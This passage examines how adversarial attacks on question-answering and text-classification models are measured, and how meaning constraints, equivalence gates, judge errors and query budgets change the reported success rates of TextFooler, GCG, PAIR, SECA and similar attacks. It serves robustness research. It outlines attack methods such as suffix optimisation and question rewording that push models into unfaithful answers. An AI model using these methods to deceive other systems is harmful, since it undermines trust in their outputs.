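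QA needs a different threshold. If the model's F1 falls from 1 to 0, the damage is 1, and S exceeds 1 for any edited question that has anything in common with the original. This happens in both case A and case B of the observatory example. With word overlap as the source similarity, case A scores 1.50 and case B scores 1.71, so the edit that changed the question scores higher than the one that preserved it. Michel and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and advised adapting the success threshold for tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong.

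### What six QA papers counted

These six papers all attack QA models, but their main figures measure different things.

| Study | Edit | Main figure | Protection for the answer or the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and Liang (2017), AddSent | adds a sentence to the passage | average F1 | crowdworkers remove sentences that contradict the gold answer |
| Cao and colleagues (2022), TASA | rewords one sentence of the passage and adds another | average F1 | automatic filters during the attack, plus a human check of a sample |
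| *In ChatGPT We Trust?* (2023) | changes the input at three levels, including characters and sentences | attack success rate | the abstract and introduction name none |
| Li and colleagues (2024), QA-Attack | replaces a few words of the passage | average F1 and exact match | a limit on the number of words, with replacements proposed by BERT |
| *SECA* (2025) | rewords the question | share of questions with at least one success in 30 tries | an LLM checks equivalence during the search |
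| Sharma and colleagues (2026) | rewords the question or adds a short suffix | share of faithful answers that become unfaithful | an LLM applies an equivalence gate at the end, after other checks during most of the searches |

The three papers that report averages give no success rate comparable to the others. SECA constrains the search, and Sharma and colleagues use both a constrained search and a gate. AddSent also constrains its distractors, but it preserves the answer rather than the passage's meaning.

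Another difficulty with success rates is that they need a cut-off before they can use overlap scores. In its general tests, *In ChatGPT We Trust?* uses two such scores, F1 for extractive questions and ROUGE-L for free-form ones, and uses accuracy for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The paper also describes a prompt that gets ChatGPT to output its confidence. Attacks that used this information had success rates 0.38 higher on average. The whole gain can be attributed to a better search only if both groups of attacks faced the same constraints.

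### Stricter constraints on text classifiers

The most thorough test of how constraints affect success comes from text classification. In 2020, Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its label. TextFooler ranks words by importance and replaces them greedily. GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate edits. The papers that introduced these attacks reported high success rates.

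For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues collected ten judgements on each of 100 successful edits. People saw the original and edited texts side by side and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

In one successful attack, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which is reasonable because "baffling" is a criticism. According to an automatic grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's increased the number of grammatical errors.

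Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its constraints. They set the new limits with human judgements:

1. People judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. This led to a minimum cosine of 0.9 between the vectors of the two words. TextFooler had used 0.5 and GeneticAttack 0.75.
2. With that limit in place, they generated edits at five minimum cosines between whole sentences, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 edits at each. They chose 0.98.
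3. They added the grammar checker, which rejects any edit that introduces an error it can detect.

The table covers attacks on BERT classifiers. IMDB, Yelp and MR contain reviews, while SNLI and MNLI test whether one sentence follows from another. The last three rows each give the success rate with one of TFAdjusted's constraints removed.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
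| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | not rated | not rated |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | not rated | not rated |
| Success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
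| Without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. In ten attempts that Morris and colleagues picked at random, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted succeeded once, by changing "clever bits" to "clever traits".

The limit on word similarity affects attack success the most, and the grammar check has almost no effect. Removing the check raises success by less than two points on every dataset, but this holds only while the other two limits are in place. The check might reject many more edits if the attack could use looser synonyms.

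TFAdjusted measures how often a synonym attack succeeds within strict limits. Its cosine limit of 0.98 also rejects good paraphrases that use different words, so it doesn't follow that 71 to 88 of every 100 attacks were invalid. We also can't tell from the average ratings how many of TextFooler's original successes people would have accepted. Applying a gate to those successes would have answered that question. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks when the edits must preserve meaning and grammar, but they leave open how models would do against equally careful paraphrases.

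The new limits also made the edits somewhat harder to notice. People asked to tell altered reviews from real ones were right 58.8% of the time for TFAdjusted and 69.2% for TextFooler.

### A ranking that depended on the constraints

TextFooler's original paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. The two attacks differed in both search method and constraints, so nobody could tell which difference caused the gap. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under each set of constraints on 1,000 examples from the MR dataset.

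| | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success under TextFooler's constraints | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Success under TFAdjusted's constraints | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Average queries to the model, TextFooler's constraints | 77 | 3,226 |
| Average queries to the model, TFAdjusted's constraints | 27 | 4,432 |

(Another table in the paper gives 86.6% instead of 91.1% for TextFooler on this dataset.)

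GeneticAttack's search did better in both comparisons, so TextFooler's earlier lead came from its looser constraints. Under the strict constraints, the gap was only 1.4 points, which chance could explain. GeneticAttack also queried the model about 42 times as often as TextFooler under the loose constraints and 164 times as often under the strict ones, so someone with a limited number of queries might still prefer TextFooler.

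Constraints also affect how useful successful attacks are as training data. From the 9,595 MR training examples, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful edits and TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's edits to the training data slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust.

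Michel and colleagues found a clearer benefit in translation. When they trained a French-to-English model only on edited sentences, unrestricted edits lowered its chrF on ordinary sentences from 55.7 to 53.4. Training on letter swaps left it at 55.6 and also reduced the damage from later letter-swap attacks. The researchers suggest that unrestricted edits hurt training because the reference translation may no longer match the edited sentence.

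### GCG's low success in *SECA*

*SECA* compares its method with GCG, which adds a suffix to the question and optimizes it token by token. The paper reports success and equivalence separately for GCG. The equivalence error is the share of edited questions that the LLM checker rejects. All figures in the table come from 218 exam questions, with up to 30 tries at each.

| Target model | Success, unedited questions | Success, SECA | Success, GCG | Equivalence error, GCG |
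| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% | 0.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% | 0.96 |

On Llama-3-3B, the checker accepted only about 3% of GCG's questions as equivalent, so requiring equivalence would reduce the success rate from 6.3% to at most about 3%. If the accepted questions fooled the model as often as the others, the rate would be 0.2%.

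GCG did poorly even though it had no constraint on meaning, whereas TextFooler succeeded far more often when its constraints were loosened. The results probably differ because Morris and colleagues kept the search fixed and *SECA* does not. Liang and colleagues explain that the gibberish suffix makes the chosen wrong answer less probable at the start, and that GCG's later steps don't make up the loss. Their hardware also limited the comparison to small models. A gate would widen SECA's lead in this experiment, because SECA's questions had already passed the same checker, but it would not change the order of the methods.

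### An equivalence gate in a QA study

Sharma and colleagues put the equivalence test into the success rate itself. Let D be the set of questions, each with a fixed passage. J(q) is 1 if an LLM judge finds the model's answer to question q faithful to the passage, and E(q, q′) is 1 if the judge finds the edited question q′ equivalent to q. The attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{q \in D} \mathbf{1}\big(J(q) = 1 \,\wedge\, J(q') = 0 \,\wedge\, E(q, q') = 1\big)}{\sum_{q \in D} \mathbf{1}\big(J(q) = 1\big)}$$

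and the adversarial accuracy is

$$\text{AA} = \frac{\sum_{q \in D} \mathbf{1}\big(J(q') = 1 \,\wedge\, E(q, q') = 1\big)}{|D|}$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

One row of their results makes the difference between the two formulas concrete. The attack PAIR, in which one language model rewrites the question and others judge the result, targeted MiniMax-M2.1 on ANAH-v2. The model's accuracy before the attack was 1.00, the ASR was 0.18 and the adversarial accuracy was 0.80. The caption says that the experiment used 100 examples, but every accuracy in that table is a multiple of 0.02, which fits 50. On that assumption, the questions divide as follows:

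| Outcome | Questions | Counts towards ASR | Counts towards adversarial accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent edit, unfaithful answer | 9 | yes | no |
| Equivalent edit, faithful answer | 40 | no | yes |
| Edit not equivalent, answer unknown | 1 | no | no |

If the edited version of the last question had passed the gate, either the ASR or the adversarial accuracy would have been 0.02 higher. Because it failed, the question lowers the adversarial accuracy without counting as a success. One such question makes little difference, but many can create a large gap between the fall in accuracy and the part due to successful attacks. In the invented case, suppose that 360 of the 400 questions still answered correctly have equivalent edits, and that the 100 questions the model originally got wrong stay wrong. The gated adversarial accuracy is then 36%, a fall of 54 percentage points, and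 successful attacks account for only 30 of those points.

The main results cover five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five commercial ones: Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and MiniMax-M2.1. The table gives the lowest and highest gated success rates in each group. FailSafeQA contains questions about long financial documents. SECA-GB uses the model's output probabilities, while SECA-BB uses only its answers.

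| Attack | Models | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | open | 0–21.1% | 0–6.8% | 2.0–27.3% |
| AutoDAN | open | 0–3.0% | 0–2.2% | 0–10.7% |
| PAIR | open | 4.4–27.0% | 4.2–25.0% | 10.3–48.1% |
| SECA-GB | open | 14.6–55.3% | 18.6–31.2% | 34.6–60.7% |
| SRA (adds a suffix) | open | 16.7–63.6% | 6.0–53.1% | 40.6–81.5% |
| PAIR | commercial | 12.2–24.0% | 16.0–24.0% | 34.9–50.0% |
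| SECA-BB | commercial | 16.0–51.1% | 10.0–40.0% | 46.7–70.3% |

With about 50 questions per cell, the individual figures are imprecise, and small differences between models could be due to chance. The 18% for MiniMax-M2.1 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 31%. The 70.3% for GPT-5-mini, which is consistent with 26 of 37 questions, has an interval of 54% to 83%. Sharma and colleagues found no general relation between a model's size and the attack success rate. Their counts include refusals.

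### What the gate removed

The most direct QA evidence on how much a gate affects results is in an appendix by Sharma and colleagues. They ran their version of GCG on FaithEval with several minimum cosine similarities between the original and edited question, then counted successes before and after the equivalence gate.

| Model and minimum cosine | Success before the gate | Success after the gate |
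| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B, 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B, 0.90 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.75 | 100% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.90 | 100% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.99 | 83.3% | 16.7% |

The model, the search and the questions are the same before and after the gate is applied, so the gate alone explains the drop in successes. Judging by the fractions, each row probably covers only 12 to 15 questions, but a drop from 15 successes out of 15 to 1 is far too large to be chance.

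Sharma and colleagues chose the limit of 0.99 because it gave the highest success after the gate. The evidence for this choice is much weaker, since the best result for Gemma is probably 3 successes out of 15, compared with none to two at the other limits. The result does fit the argument that the gate rejects a smaller share of successes when the search stays close to the original. They report a "rejection rate" of 60% for Gemma at 0.99, but this is a share of all attacked questions, and the gate rejected three quarters of the successes.

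Without the gate, GCG might have looked like the strongest attack on these two models. Its raw success rates at 0.99 were 80% and 83%, while SRA had the highest gated rates on the same dataset, at 69% and 71%. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and the paper gives no raw rates for the other attacks.

For PAIR and SECA-BB, the final gate seems to have removed almost nothing. When a model answered every original question faithfully, the ASR and the adversarial accuracy add up to 1 only if every edit passed the gate. The commercial results contain 12 such combinations of model, dataset and attack, and the sum is exactly 1 in all but the MiniMax row, where the gate rejected one edit. Both attacks already use an LLM to check equivalence during the search, so a second check by a similar judge adds little protection.

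### Errors in the gate

The accuracy of the gated figures depends on the judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The two annotators who checked its hallucination verdicts also checked its equivalence verdicts. When the judge called an edit equivalent, the first annotator agreed 81.5% of the time and the second 89.3%. The judge accepted 88.0% of the edits that the first annotator considered equivalent and 80.6% of those that the second did. It therefore accepts some edits that it should reject and rejects some that it should accept, whereas SECA's checker's measured mistakes were all wrong acceptances.

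A counted success is valid only if the judge is right about both the equivalence of the edit and the faithfulness of the answer. One annotator confirmed only 75% of the hallucinations the judge marked, and the other confirmed 87%. If the two kinds of error were independent and just as common among successful attacks, about 61% of the counted successes would be valid according to the first annotator and 78% according to the second. A reported success rate of 50% would then correspond to about 31% or 39%. These are not corrected rates, because they leave out real successes that the judge missed and the assumption of independence is untested.

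One printed attack illustrates the first kind of error. The original question describes a disease of Tasmanian devils and asks for its best description. PAIR's version asks which "modern biological classification best fits an organism" that spreads by contact and causes rapid cancerous growth. MiniMax-M2.1 answers "Transmissible cancer", which is a sensible reply to the new question. This answer contradicts the passage, which describes the disease as non-infectious, but the edited question is hardly equivalent to the original.

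The judge is also one of the commercial models under attack, so it might favour its own answers. Sharma and colleagues compared its verdicts on answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the two annotators was 0.83 and 0.89 on Gemini's answers, and 0.81 for both annotators on GPT's. They conclude that the judge doesn't favour its own answers. The kappas support this, but a small bias remains possible, because one annotator confirmed 90.5% of the hallucinations that the judge marked in Gemini's answers and only 72.7% of those in GPT's. The other annotator's figures were much closer, at 76.2% and 72.2%.

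### Comparisons between papers

Success rates from two papers may not be comparable even when the model and the name of the attack are the same. *SECA* reports success rates of 80.3% on Llama-3.2-3B and 81.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, which it calls Llama-3-3B and Llama-3-8B. Sharma and colleagues attacked the same two models with SECA-GB and report 22.2% to 59.3% on the first and 20.4% to 60.7% on the second. The tests differed, so the lower rates don't show that the attack had become weaker or the models safer. The first study used multiple-choice exam questions and gave the model 30 randomly sampled tries. The second used free-form questions about a passage and one answer from greedy decoding, and its search aimed for a refusal instead of a wrong option.

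The number of tries allowed can alone change an attack's success rate. On US history questions, SECA succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 92% of the time when allowed 30 tries, but 40% of the time when allowed one. A success rate based on 30 tries therefore can't be compared with one based on a single try.

GCG's success rates differ even more. Before any equivalence gate, it succeeded 6.3% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B in *SECA* and between 83% and 100% of the time on Llama-3.2-1B in the study by Sharma and colleagues. In *SECA*, GCG appended gibberish and succeeded only if the model gave a wrong option with a false or unfaithful explanation. In the Sharma study, it replaced words inside the question, and any answer that the judge called unfaithful counted as a success.

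Average scores aren't directly comparable across attacks either. TASA lowered a BERT model's F1 on SQuAD from 88.2 to 50.9, and QA-Attack lowered T5's from 88.9 to 4.67. The starting scores are almost equal, but the attacks edit the passage in different ways and target different models. T5's lower final score could reflect a stronger attack, a weaker model or more edits that destroyed the answer.

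Comparisons within one study are safer if the models, questions and tests stay fixed, but the attacks should also have similar budgets. Sharma and colleagues say that SECA-BB generally outperforms PAIR, and it has the higher success rate in 11 of the 15 commercial results. However, their settings appear to allow SECA-BB up to 450 rewordings per question and PAIR only 50, so some of SECA-BB's advantage may come from the larger number of attempts.
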